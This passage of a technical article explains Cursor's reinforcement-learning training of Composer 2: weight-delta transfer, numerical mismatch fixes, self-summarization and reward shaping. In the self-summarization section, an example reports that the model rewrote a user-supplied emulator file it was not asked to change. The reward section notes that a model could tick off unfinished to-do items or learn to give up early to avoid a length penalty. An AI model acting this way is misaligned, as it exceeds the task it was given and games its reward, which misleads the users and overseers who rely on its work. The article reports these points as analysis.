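One way to send the weights faster is RDMA, which lets one machine write into another's memory without involving its processor or operating system. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes using it to send weights straight from the training GPUs to the inference GPUs. But RDMA networks normally connect machines within a single data centre, and Cursor's machines were on two continents.

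Cursor and Fireworks sent only the differences between one version of the weights and the next, which are small because of rounding. The trainer makes tiny changes to a precise copy of each weight, but the inference engine receives a rounded copy, which often stays the same. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the values available near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. If each update moves a weight by 0.000001, it takes about 60 updates in the same direction to reach the next value. At any one step, only about one such weight in 60, or 1.6 per cent, changes in the rounded copy.

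Fireworks AI observed something close to this invented example. More than 98 per cent of BF16 weights stayed exactly the same from one checkpoint to the next. In its sample setup, the difference averaged 20.3 GiB, compared with 1,024 GiB for the full model. Cursor reports "a handful of gigabytes" for Composer 2, while Dzhulgakov spoke of a file perhaps 20 times smaller than the model, or about 50 gigabytes. Cursor's lower figure could reflect a less precise format, in which even fewer weights change. At any of these sizes, the transfer is practical over an ordinary connection, where 20 gigabytes take about 16 seconds.

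A transfer works as follows:

1. Each training GPU compares its part of the weights with the part it last uploaded, and compresses the difference.
2. The GPUs upload their parts in parallel to shared cloud storage, in the background, while training continues.
3. Each inference cluster downloads the differences and rebuilds the new weights exactly, bit for bit.
4. The engine pauses, loads the new weights and resumes its rollouts.

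Dzhulgakov said the new weights usually arrived in under a minute, and in a few minutes at worst, and that the engine paused for perhaps 30 seconds. With a new version every 5 to 15 minutes, the pauses would take up 3 to 10 per cent of inference time.

When the weights are rebuilt from a chain of differences, one damaged file would spoil every later version. Fireworks AI therefore starts the chain from a full snapshot, publishes new full checkpoints at intervals, and verifies each reconstruction with checksums. Over 50 steps of the sample setup, this scheme reduced the total transfer by about 94 per cent, roughly the saving expected from sending two full checkpoints and 48 differences.

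### Recovering from faults

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor monitored the training machines throughout the run. When one failed, the trainer stopped giving it work and continued with a standby machine that was already running. The inference and environment services ran separately from the training job, so their many partial or complete outages didn't stop it. Cursor could also update the code during the run. Each old process finished its current requests before a new one replaced it.

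If the whole job stops, an ordinary checkpoint restores the weights but not the rollouts, which may have taken thousands of machines hours to produce. Cursor saved rollouts at two stages. Before scoring, it used Anyrun's snapshots so that the coding environments could be restored and scored. Once a group of attempts was scored, Cursor stored the text and the advantages, along with the version of the model that generated the text. After a restart, the scheduler used the version to decide whether to load the group or start new work, because the trainer might otherwise have learned from badly outdated attempts.

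### Dividing a long rollout among GPUs

A single rollout can be too long for one GPU to process efficiently, so Cursor splits it among several, a technique called context parallelism. Attention takes more computation for later tokens, so giving each GPU an equal length of text would divide the work unevenly.

Take four GPUs and a sequence cut into eight equal chunks, numbered 0 to 7. The tokens in chunk $i$ need comparing with $i$ whole earlier chunks and, on average, half of their own, so the chunk's attention work is $i + \tfrac{1}{2}$. If the first GPU took chunks 0 and 1 and the last took chunks 6 and 7, their work would be 2 and 14, and the first would spend most of its time waiting. Cursor instead pairs chunk $i$ with chunk $7-i$:

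$$\left(i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(7 - i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 8$$

Each GPU now has 8 units of work, so the attention calculation takes a little over half as long as it would if the slowest GPU had 14.

In the RL phase, Cursor split each sequence into 16 chunks across eight GPUs. It used only two GPUs per sequence in continued pretraining, where most sequences were much shorter. The GPUs must share information about earlier tokens, which Kimi K2.5's attention mechanism can store in compressed form. They exchange the compressed version and each GPU expands it. This repeats a small calculation on every GPU but reduces the data sent between them.

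Rollouts also differ greatly in length. Before each step, Cursor's software sorts them into batches that need similar amounts of computation, taking into account the extra attention computation for longer rollouts.

### The same weights can give different probabilities

Even with identical weights, the inference engine and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round up to 101. A large model needs billions of additions, and the two programs do them in different orders.

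The effect is usually harmless when people use a model, but Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that it can ruin an RL run, which learns from a very weak signal. Both programs could add numbers in a fixed order, which would remove almost all of the difference but might make the system two or three times slower. Cursor and Fireworks looked for measures that remove perhaps 90 per cent of the difference and slow the system by a few per cent.

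A small average difference between the two programs' probabilities can hide the problem. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average was small but that the difference reached 1.0 for a few extreme tokens, meaning one program gave them a probability of almost 1 and the other almost 0.

### Recording which experts the model used

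Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding because the router makes an all-or-nothing choice. The problem is easiest to see with one token and a router that picks two of four experts:

| Expert | Score in the inference engine | Score in the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1000 | 2.1000 |
| B | 1.3001 | 1.2999 |
| C | 1.3000 | 1.3000 |
| D | 0.4000 | 0.4000 |

The inference engine uses experts A and B, but the trainer uses A and C. The two systems' scores for B differ by only 0.0002, yet B and C may give very different results. The trainer also adjusts the weights of C, which wasn't used to generate the token.

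With router replay, the inference engine records the experts it used for each token in each layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes its own scores to decide how much each expert counts. In the version that Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), A's share of the output is

$$g_A = \frac{e^{2.1000}}{e^{2.1000} + e^{1.2999}} \approx 0.69$$

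and B's is 0.31. Because these shares depend on the trainer's scores, the router can still learn.

Ma and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through a training program. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Replay halved the KL divergence between the two programs, to almost the level of a smaller Qwen model without experts. In RL for software engineering, training without replay collapsed after about 90 steps, and the best checkpoint fixed 31.8 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. With replay, training stayed stable and the best checkpoint fixed 38.6 per cent. In a separate speed test, replay slowed training by about 3 per cent.

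Replay may help Kimi K2.5 less. Ma and colleagues also tested Moonlight, a small mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot, and found much less mismatch before replay than in the Qwen model. Replay still cut Moonlight's mismatch by about half.

Replaying a recorded expert could do harm if the trainer's router now gives it a very low score. Suppose that B's score has fallen to −3 by the time the rollout arrives. Sending the token through B would then produce a result far from anything the current model would compute. Cursor therefore added a plausibility filter, which sets a minimum score based on the experts the trainer's own router would pick and replaces any recorded expert below that minimum with one of the router's candidates. In the table, B scores only slightly below C, so the filter would keep it, but at −3 the filter would replace it with C. Cursor found that the filter reduced the mismatch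 for the worst tokens, measured at the 99th percentile. It hasn't published the minimum score or the size of the improvement.

Replay also conflicts with changing the weights mid-rollout. If the engine recomputes its cache after the change, the router processes the earlier text again and may choose different experts. Tokens written before the change depend on the first set of choices and later tokens depend on the second, but a single training pass can't replay both. Ma and colleagues describe three solutions. The trainer can process the earlier part twice, which requires extra computation. The engine can reuse the old choices when it recomputes the cache, which complicates the software, or it can keep the old cache, which leaves intermediate results outdated. Cursor used both replay and mid-rollout weight changes but hasn't explained how it combined them.

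### Numbers with four bits

Cursor wanted fast inference, so it used a number format with very few bits, which makes rounding errors much larger. Models store numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest hold its digits. BF16 has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits. Numbers with fewer bits use less memory, and recent chips can multiply them faster, but they can represent far fewer values. A 4-bit number with two exponent bits and one digit bit can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

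To cover other sizes, a program stores scales alongside the numbers. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has two levels of scale. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale $s$, and a larger group shares a 32-bit outer scale $g$. A 4-bit value $c$ then stands for the number

$$\hat{x} = g \cdot s \cdot c$$

The block scales bring the total to 4.5 bits per number. MXFP8, the format used in continued pretraining, has 8-bit numbers and one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, for a total of 8.25 bits per number.

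In standard NVFP4, one outer scale covers a whole tensor, here a grid of numbers with a row for each token. Cursor tried this and the RL run diverged. It then gave each token its own outer scale, which added some computation but stopped the divergence.

### How a later token can change an earlier one

The program sets the outer scale by dividing the largest number in the group by 2,688, which is the largest 4-bit value, 6, times the largest block scale, 448. Suppose an early token has a block containing 6 and 2.45, and 6 is the largest number in the token's row. The table shows what happens to this block when the whole tensor shares one outer scale, first if the later token contains nothing larger than 6, then if it contains a 9.

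| | Later token's largest number is 6 | Later token's largest number is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer scale $g$ | 6/2,688 | 9/2,688 |
| Ideal block scale for the early token | 448 | 298.67 |
| Nearest 8-bit value $s$ | 448 | 288 |
| Value of one unit, $g \cdot s$ | 1 | 0.964 |
| The early token's 6 becomes | 6 | 5.79 |
| The early token's 2.45 becomes | 2 | 2.89 |

The early token's numbers are the same in both columns, but the 9 in the later token changes how the program rounds them. With a separate scale for each token, the first column always applies.

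The trainer processes the whole rollout at once, so with a shared scale it would compute an early token's probability partly from later text, which did not exist when the model wrote that token. The policy gradient requires probabilities that depend only on earlier text, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* identifies this leak as a source of biased gradients. A shared scale also makes a token's result depend on the other text in its batch, which differs between the trainer and the inference engine. Cursor attributes the divergence to this second effect.

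*miniTE* (2026), a project by InfiX.ai and Nvidia that cites Cursor's work, confirms that a token's result can depend on the other tokens. The project kept certain tokens fixed and swapped the others. In a standard NVFP4 setup, the fixed tokens' results changed in five of six swaps. When each token had its own scale, those results never changed.

Other evidence suggests that a shared scale doesn't always make training fail. In the same project, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 1,000 steps with standard NVFP4, helped by a capped importance-sampling correction. It averaged 54.6 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the version with a scale per token and 58.8 for BF16. Each figure comes from a single training run. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also reports that RL with NVFP4 training matched BF16's reward, though with responses of only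 about 400 tokens. Composer 2's rollouts were much longer, so small errors had many more chances to build up.

### Exact division and a more precise backward pass

To convert a number to 4 bits, the program divides it by the scales. GPUs offer a correctly rounded division and a faster approximate one. When Cursor used the approximate version for NVFP4, training diverged after about a hundred steps. At 5 to 15 minutes per step, this took about 8 to 25 hours, so a short test could easily have missed the fault. Cursor has used approximate division for MXFP8 since Composer 1 without divergence.

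Cursor gives no reason for the difference, but the wide gaps between 4-bit values may explain it. A tiny error can push a number across the midpoint between 2 and 3, so that it rounds to 3 instead of 2, a 50% increase. Neighbouring values in the 8-bit format are normally no more than 12.5% apart, so the same error has a smaller effect.

Cursor used NVFP4 only for the forward pass through the experts. The forward pass computes the token probabilities, which must match those of the inference engine, so the trainer needed the same 4-bit format. The backward pass computes the gradients and happens only in the trainer, so Cursor could use higher precision there and chose MXFP8 for stability.

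The speed advantage of 4-bit numbers also depends on good software. In *miniTE*'s tests on a machine with eight B300 chips, standard NVFP4 training was about 5 per cent slower than BF16. The project's reorganised version, which spends less time preparing the numbers, was 39 per cent faster than BF16.

### Correcting the mismatch that remains

Cursor's measures probably did not make the trainer and the inference engine match completely. *miniTE* compared two such programs in NVFP4 and found that expert outputs still differed when both used the same experts in a layer. Giving each token its own scale in the inference engine alone didn't reduce the gap. The order of additions, the rounding and other details also have to match.

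Some of the remaining mismatch comes from old weights and some from arithmetic. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how to separate them. Let $p$ be the trainer's current probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability with the weights that wrote it, and $q$ the probability in the inference engine:

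$$\log p - \log q = \underbrace{(\log p - \log p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{old weights}} + \underbrace{(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q)}_{\text{arithmetic}}$$

In their experiments, the arithmetic part stayed roughly constant during training. The part due to old weights could keep growing, because a biased update moves the trainer further from the model that generates the rollouts, which makes the next update more biased.

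Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle for 40 steps. In one set of runs, the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, and in the other, it kept the initial weights throughout. They tried importance sampling with a cap of 2, and also centering, which subtracts the average gradient over the tokens the engine might have chosen at each point. With neither of these sources of mismatch, the trained model solved 46.5 per cent of the test puzzles.

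| Correction | Solved with 8-bit engine | Solved with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Old weights did far more damage, and no correction fully repaired it. This supports Cursor's decision to send new weights after every step. The bottom of the range is less worrying for Composer 2 than it looks, because it comes from a tiny model trained with a high learning rate, and by the last step the rollouts came from weights 39 updates old.

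For mixture-of-experts models, corrections face the further problem of rare, extreme tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, traced many of these to the two programs choosing different experts. They also found that an ordinary cap treats tokens unevenly. If $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token, the importance ratio is

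$$\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q} = p_{\text{old}} + (1-p_{\text{old}})\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is about 1.02 for a token with a probability of 0.99, but 2.5 for one with a probability of 0.1. A cap of 2 would affect only the unlikely token, even though the disagreement is equally large for both. Their method lowers the cap as the token's probability rises. In tests on three mixture-of-experts models, it had the best average mathematics score of the methods they compared.

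Removing the mismatch at its source may make such corrections unnecessary. When Ma and colleagues added capped importance sampling to router replay, the results didn't clearly improve, and some runs got worse. But their runs used fresh rollouts, so the finding applies to differences in arithmetic and routing. Cursor also had to handle rollouts generated with old weights, and it hasn't published how many updates behind a rollout could be before the scheduler discarded it.

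## Training for tasks that outgrow the context window

A long coding task can produce more text than the model can process at once. If each action and its result add 1,000 tokens on average, 200 actions fill Composer 2's 200,000-token context window. Cursor's pretraining on long sequences helped the model use this window but did not remove the limit. Yet Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor pushes the model to work through millions of tokens during RL.

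When the context window fills up, coding agents usually use compaction, which means the harness replaces the old context with something shorter so the model can continue. The harness may prompt a model for a summary or drop the oldest text. Researchers have also tried storing the old context as vectors (lists of numbers), but this is much slower so far, according to Cassano and Rush in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. Cursor published that article on 17 March 2026, two days before Composer 2's release.

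All of these methods can lose details that matter later. Whoever writes a summarising prompt has to guess what future tasks will need. Cursor instead made summarising part of RL, so the model could learn from the results which details to keep. Cursor first used this technique, called self-summarization, in Composer 1.5.

### How self-summarization works

Cassano and Rush describe a loop of four steps:

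1. The model works on the task until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. The model thinks about what to keep and then writes the summary.
4. The model continues from a new context, which contains the summary and some information about the session, such as the state of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. When this context fills up, the loop starts again.

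The codebase stays as it was, so the model can reopen a file that is no longer in its context, but it can't as easily recover the reason for an earlier decision or a fact it no longer knows to look for.

A rollout can therefore consist of several generations, each starting from the summary that ended the one before. Let $c_k$ be the context at the start of generation $k$, $w_k$ the model's work in that generation, and $m_k$ the summary at its end. The last generation has no summary. Cursor's policy gradient then pushes the weights in the direction

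$$(R-\bar{R})\sum_{k}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid c_k) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_k \mid c_k, w_k)\Big]$$

where $R-\bar{R}$ is the attempt's advantage. As before, the formula leaves out the tool results, and every token that the model wrote gets the same advantage, now including the tokens of the summaries. Cassano said that this trains the model both to write a good summary and to follow it.

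### When a summary drops a fact

Suppose the online shop wants its whole export system rewritten, a job that takes 150 actions. At action 20, the model reads a configuration file and learns that the accounting program rejects any file with more than 10,000 rows. At action 90, the context is full and the model writes a summary. At action 130, it writes the code that saves the export.

In two of four attempts, the summary includes the limit, and the model later splits large exports into several files. In the other two, the summary describes the new code in detail but leaves out the limit, and the model saves everything in one file. The project's own tests use small exports, so they pass in all four attempts. The scorer also tries an export of 50,000 rows, which fails in the two attempts where the summary left out the limit.

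The two successful attempts get an advantage of 0.5 and the other two get −0.5. Training raises the probability of the two summaries that include the limit and lowers that of the two that omit it, even though the failure came 40 actions later. The model read the configuration file in all four attempts, so the changes to that action's probability roughly cancel. Over many tasks like this, the model should learn to include such limits in its summaries.

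### Cursor's tests of self-summarization

Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned compaction prompt on hard software tasks from CursorBench. They tested both methods with a summary every 80,000 tokens and again with one every 40,000.

The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections describing what to preserve, and it produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. With both triggers, self-summarization halved what Cassano and Rush call the error from compaction.

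Cursor doesn't define this error, but it probably means the points that a model loses because of compaction. If a model scored 60 with its full history and 52 with the prompted summaries, halving the loss would raise its score to 56. If the prompted summaries lowered the score by only two points, the same 50 per cent reduction would add one point. The post's text gives no scores that would show which case is closer.

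The test also favours the trained model because Composer had practised continuing from its own short summaries, but not from long ones with a dozen sections. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading summaries better rather than writing them better. Customers still benefit, since the same model writes and reads the summaries, but another agent might gain less from Composer's summaries.

Self-summarization also saves computation. When the model writes a summary, the inference engine's key-value cache already covers the old context, so the engine only has to process the short request and generate the summary. A separate summarizing model would have to process all 80,000 tokens.

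The post's one long example is `make-doom-for-mips`, a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The user supplies the source code of the game Doom and a program, `vm.js`, that emulates a computer with a MIPS processor. The agent has to make the game run in the emulator and save each frame as an image. An early research checkpoint of Composer solved the task in 170 turns, and at one point reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000.

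The model wrote that summary while the game was still failing. It recorded that no image had appeared and that the program had ended in its `abort` function, and it listed what to check next. It also kept small facts that would be hard to rediscover, such as that the build must not remove the program's symbol table, which `vm.js` uses to find where to start.

According to the summary, the model had also rewritten the memory system of `vm.js` because the original ran out of memory. The user had provided that file to run the game and hadn't asked for changes to it. Cassano and Rush don't discuss whether the final solution depended on the altered file. They also chose a successful example and give no success rate for this task or others of similar length.

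### One score for hundreds of actions

In the export example, the result depended only on the summary, but real attempts can fail for many other reasons. Suppose 80 per cent of attempts succeed if the summary keeps the row limit and 30 per cent succeed if it doesn't. One good summary in five is then part of a failed attempt, and training usually makes that summary less likely.

The correct signal emerges only as an average over many attempts. Suppose that a choice raises the chance of success by $\delta$, and that $m$ attempts are split equally between making the choice and not making it. With rewards of 0 or 1, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of at most $1/\sqrt{m}$. For the true difference to be twice that large,

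$$m = \frac{4}{\delta^2}$$

For the summary, $\delta$ is 0.5 and 16 attempts are enough. A choice that changes the success rate by 5 percentage points needs 1,600 attempts, and one that changes it by 1 point needs 40,000. Because Cursor never reuses a prompt, evidence about small choices has to build up over similar situations in different tasks. Cassano acknowledged that assigning credit gets harder as attempts get longer and that it takes "a bunch of tricks", but didn't name them.

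Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) report the closest published test of Cursor's approach in *CompactionRL*. They first measured how much summaries matter by keeping one model as the agent and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent fixed 49.0 to 55.5 per cent of 200 bugs sampled from SWE-bench Verified, depending on the summariser.

They then trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, in several ways. All the results below allow up to three compactions per task.

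| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| RL without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| RL with compaction, summaries not rewarded | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| RL with compaction, same advantage for every part (SUPO) | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL | **66.4%** | **26.2%** |

Rewarding the summaries added 1.9 points on one benchmark and 4.5 on the other. On a smaller model, it added 1.5 and 7.8. These gains support Cursor's decision to include summaries in the reward.

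SUPO, a method from 2025, had less encouraging results for Cursor. Like Composer 2's training, SUPO compares attempts within a group and gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. The model trained with SUPO scored only two points higher than the untrained model on SWE-bench Verified and no higher on Terminal-Bench. CompactionRL instead uses PPO, which trains a second model, called a critic, to predict reward. PPO can use these predictions to give different tokens different advantages.

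CompactionRL also reduces the credit for early work. It multiplies each segment's advantages by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote after that segment and $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma\lambda$ is $1 - 1/30{,}000$, a segment followed by 30,000 more tokens keeps about 37 per cent of its advantage. Without this correction, the scores fell by 3.4 and 3.7 points.

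But the critic may not explain the whole difference from SUPO. When Li and colleagues stopped weighting every token equally in the loss, CompactionRL's score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 60.0 per cent, because short summaries then counted for too much compared with long stretches of work. Cursor probably avoided this problem by removing GRPO's division by length. It also trained Composer 2 with far more computation than these models had, which helps when the training signal is weak. The developers of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, have since adopted CompactionRL in their training.

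### How Composer 2.5 assigns credit

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor kept the final reward and added feedback on individual messages. Cursor gives the example of a rollout in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, and if the attempt succeeds, ordinary RL makes the mistaken call more likely.

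With the new method, Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools. The same model, reading the context with the hint, serves as a teacher. The model without the hint is the student, and an extra loss moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only. In the usual form of this technique, called on-policy distillation, each token $a$ that the student wrote gets the weight

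$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{context with hint})}{\pi(a \mid \text{context})}$$

Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.30 and a valid one 0.60, and the hint changes these to 0.01 and 0.89. The weight is then −3.4 for the missing tool and 0.4 for the valid one. The student learns from the mistake directly, without needing thousands of final rewards to identify it.

This works best for mistakes that someone can recognise immediately. Cursor used it for behaviours ranging from coding style to communication. If a summary omits a row limit, the mistake may not be noticed until the export fails, so a system that writes hints would first have to trace the failure back to the summary. Cursor doesn't explain how it finds the messages to correct or who writes the hints, and doesn't mention using hints on summaries.

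Cursor also hasn't published a comparison of Composer 2.5 with and without the hints. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so it's unclear how much of its overall improvement came from the hints.

### Using the full history as the hint

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) applies a similar idea to summaries. After a good summary, the model should act as it would have with the full history, so the teacher is the same model with the old context restored. For each token after the summary, the trainer compares the teacher's probabilities with those of the model that has only the summary. It penalises the summary if the two differ a lot, and also moves the model's later actions towards the teacher's.

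They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to work with a window of 32,000 tokens:

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Final reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Final reward and RECAP | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Final reward, 128,000-token window, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

On the coding benchmark, training with the final reward alone raised the score by one point. RECAP added another 4.3 points and reduced the average number of tool calls from 159 to 146, perhaps because the model repeated less of its earlier work. Even with RECAP, the model did worse than one trained with a window large enough to avoid compaction.

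Penalising bad summaries alone lowered the web research score by 1.5 points and raised the coding score by 1.1. The gains above 4 points appeared only when Jiang and colleagues also trained the actions that followed the summaries. This fits Cassano's view that the model must learn to use a summary as well as write one.

RECAP would be harder to apply to Composer 2. The teacher has to process the old context and the new work together, which can require almost twice the normal window. RECAP would also penalise a summary for changing the model's behaviour, even if the change is an improvement. For example, a summary that leaves out 50 failed ideas might lead to better actions than the full history. The final reward has to correct for this penalty.

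### Other ways to manage a long history

Some methods don't compress the whole history into one summary. *ECHO* (2026) has the model choose up to eight earlier turns to carry forward, while the harness automatically keeps the latest three. If the attempt succeeds, the chosen turns receive extra credit. This makes it easier to trace which turns helped, but separate turns may not capture a lesson learned over fifty turns.

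Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let the agent open a branch for a subtask. When the subtask is finished, only a short account of the outcome stays in the agent's context. Additional rewards during the attempt encourage the agent to divide the work well. On web research and software tasks, their agent matched or beat agents that kept their whole history, with an active context a tenth of the size, and did significantly better than agents that relied on summaries. A coding task such as finding one bug may be harder to divide, because the agent often doesn't know what the subtasks are until it has explored.

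Another way to assign credit is to find turns where different attempts received exactly the same output from the environment, and compare what the model did next. GiGPO, one of the methods tested in *Self-Credit* (2026), does this. In coding, such matches probably become rare once the attempts have edited different lines.

A company that can't train its agent has fewer ways to manage context. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) found that leading models could manage their own context without extra training and use much less of it, but most then did worse on their tasks. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trains a separate context manager and leaves the agent unchanged. Cursor could train Composer itself, so it didn't need a separate manager.

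### What "hundreds of actions" means

At launch, Cursor wrote that Composer 2 could solve "challenging tasks requiring hundreds of actions". The only detailed example is the Doom task, which took 170 turns. By the *Composer 2 Technical Report*'s definition, an action can include several tool calls, so 170 turns may well have involved more than 200 calls. But the example comes from an early checkpoint, and Cursor hasn't published success rates by task length.

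Typical tasks are much shorter. Dzhulgakov's example of a training session had about 50 turns. In Cursor's later results for CursorBench 3.1, Composer 2.5 averaged 37 steps per task. A good score on this benchmark is mostly evidence about performance on shorter tasks, though the average may include a few very long ones.

More steps can reflect useful work. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 36 steps per task and scored 64.2 per cent at its low effort setting, compared with 76 steps and 72.9 per cent at its maximum setting. But a model can also take more steps because it works inefficiently. The 4-billion-parameter model in Jiang and colleagues' tests averaged about 150 tool calls on SWE-bench Verified, where a typical fix changes no more than about ten lines. A better model might need 20 calls for the same bug.

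The number of actions an agent takes doesn't show how many hours the task would take a person. To estimate that, researchers have to time skilled people on the same tasks. An agent that checks a slow build once a minute can take 100 actions while replacing almost no human work, and one that finds a subtle fault in eight actions may save a programmer a day. Cursor gives no human times for the Doom task or for CursorBench, so its claim about actions can't be converted into hours. The technical report says Cursor wants future Composer models to handle tasks that would take people hours, and that this will require better ways to learn from rewards that arrive late.

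## Rewarding good conduct and short work

Suppose two attempts at the shop's export bug both pass every test. In one, the model changes a single comparison, adds a test and explains the fault in two sentences. In the other, it rewrites the whole export module, leaves debugging output in the code, takes twenty minutes and ends with a two-page report. A reward based only on the tests would be the same for both. The programmer would much prefer the first attempt, because someone has to wait for the agent, review its changes and maintain the code.

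Cursor therefore added auxiliary rewards to the score for the code. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, these cover coding style, communication and poor use of the product's tools, such as creating to-do list items and leaving them unfinished. Another penalty grows with the amount of work the model does in an attempt.

Cursor hasn't published how it combines these terms. The simplest way would be a weighted sum:

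$$R = R_{\text{code}} + \sum_j w_j b_j - \lambda\,C(x)$$

Here $R_{\text{code}}$ is the score for the code, each $b_j$ measures one behaviour, and $C(x)$ is the length penalty. The weights $w_j$ and $\lambda$ set how much the behaviours and the length penalty count relative to the code score. For example, if working code adds 1 to the reward and an abandoned to-do list subtracts 0.1, abandoning the list increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of working code by more than 10 percentage points. Weights that are too small hardly change the model's behaviour, while weights that are too large train it to be tidy at the expense of correct code.

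A program can check a to-do list at the end of an attempt, but judging whether a message is clear probably takes another language model. A check that reads only the list would give the same result whether the model finished the work, ticked off items it hadn't done, or never made a list. If the model stopped making lists, long jobs would suffer most, because the remaining tasks have to carry over when the model summarises its context.

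### The length penalty

The penalty depends on $x$, a weighted combination of six quantities. Four are counts of tokens, in the model's thinking, its tool calls, the tools' output and the final message. The others are the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Cursor's formula is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Its derivative gives the marginal cost, the price of a little more work:

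$$C'(x) = \frac{(1-q)\,k\,(1+kx)^{-q}}{k(1-q)} = (1+kx)^{-q}$$

For any positive $k$ and $q$, this price starts at 1 and falls as the attempt gets longer. With $q = 0$, it would stay at 1 and the penalty would simply be $x$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the penalty is $2(\sqrt{1+x}-1)$:

| Work $x$ | Penalty $C(x)$ | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

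The longest attempt in the table involves 33 times as much work as the one at $x = 3$, but its penalty is only nine times as large. Cursor says it chose this shape because users notice any extra effort on an easy task, whereas a few more steps hardly matter in a job with hundreds of tool calls. For example, an extra thirty seconds is noticeable when renaming a variable but not in a forty-minute job.

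The curve also keeps hard tasks worth attempting. Suppose working code earns a reward of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05. A correct solution at $x = 99$ receives a penalty of 0.9, leaving a reward of 0.1, which is still better than the zero for giving up immediately. If the penalty were 0.05 for every unit of work, it would total 4.95, and the model would learn to give up. Cursor could lower that rate until the penalty for the hard task was 0.9 again, but the penalty for an easy task at $x = 3$ would then be about 0.03 instead of 0.1, too small to discourage unnecessary work.

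The model is still under pressure to be brief on long tasks, though. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward, so only differences in length between attempts at the same task count. Suppose the lengths vary by 20 per cent either way. The penalties of the longest and shortest attempts then differ by 0.6 on the easy task and 4.0 on the hard one. With a penalty proportional to length, the differences would be 1.2 and 39.6. The curved penalty therefore reduces the imbalance between the two tasks from 33-fold to less than 7-fold. A $q$ close to 1 would nearly remove it.

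A length penalty can also teach a model to give up. If the hard task succeeds only half the time, a full attempt gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is worse than quitting. This is a particular problem when every attempt in a group fails, because their rewards may then differ only by length. With two failures at $x = 3$ and two at $x = 99$, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.9, so the quick failures get an advantage of 0.4. Training would then reinforce quitting early on tasks the model can't yet solve. Cursor could prevent this by penalizing length only in successful attempts, or reduce the risk with a small $\lambda$. It hasn't disclosed whether it does either, or its values of $k$, $q$ and $\lambda$.

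Cursor reports that the penalty led the model to learn efficient behaviours, such as making several tool calls in parallel. In the shop example, the first search returned three files. The model could read them one at a time in three turns or request them all in one. If a turn adds 1 to $x$ and a tool call adds 0.2, the parallel version lowers $x$ from 3.6 to 1.6 and the penalty from 2.3 to 1.2. Taking fewer turns also shortens the user's wait. The model can't combine calls when one depends on another's result, so the search must still come first. Because $x$ includes the tools' output, requesting twenty files just in case would raise the penalty. Cursor doesn't report how common parallel calls became or compare the results with a run that lacked the penalty.

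### Habits that appeared in training

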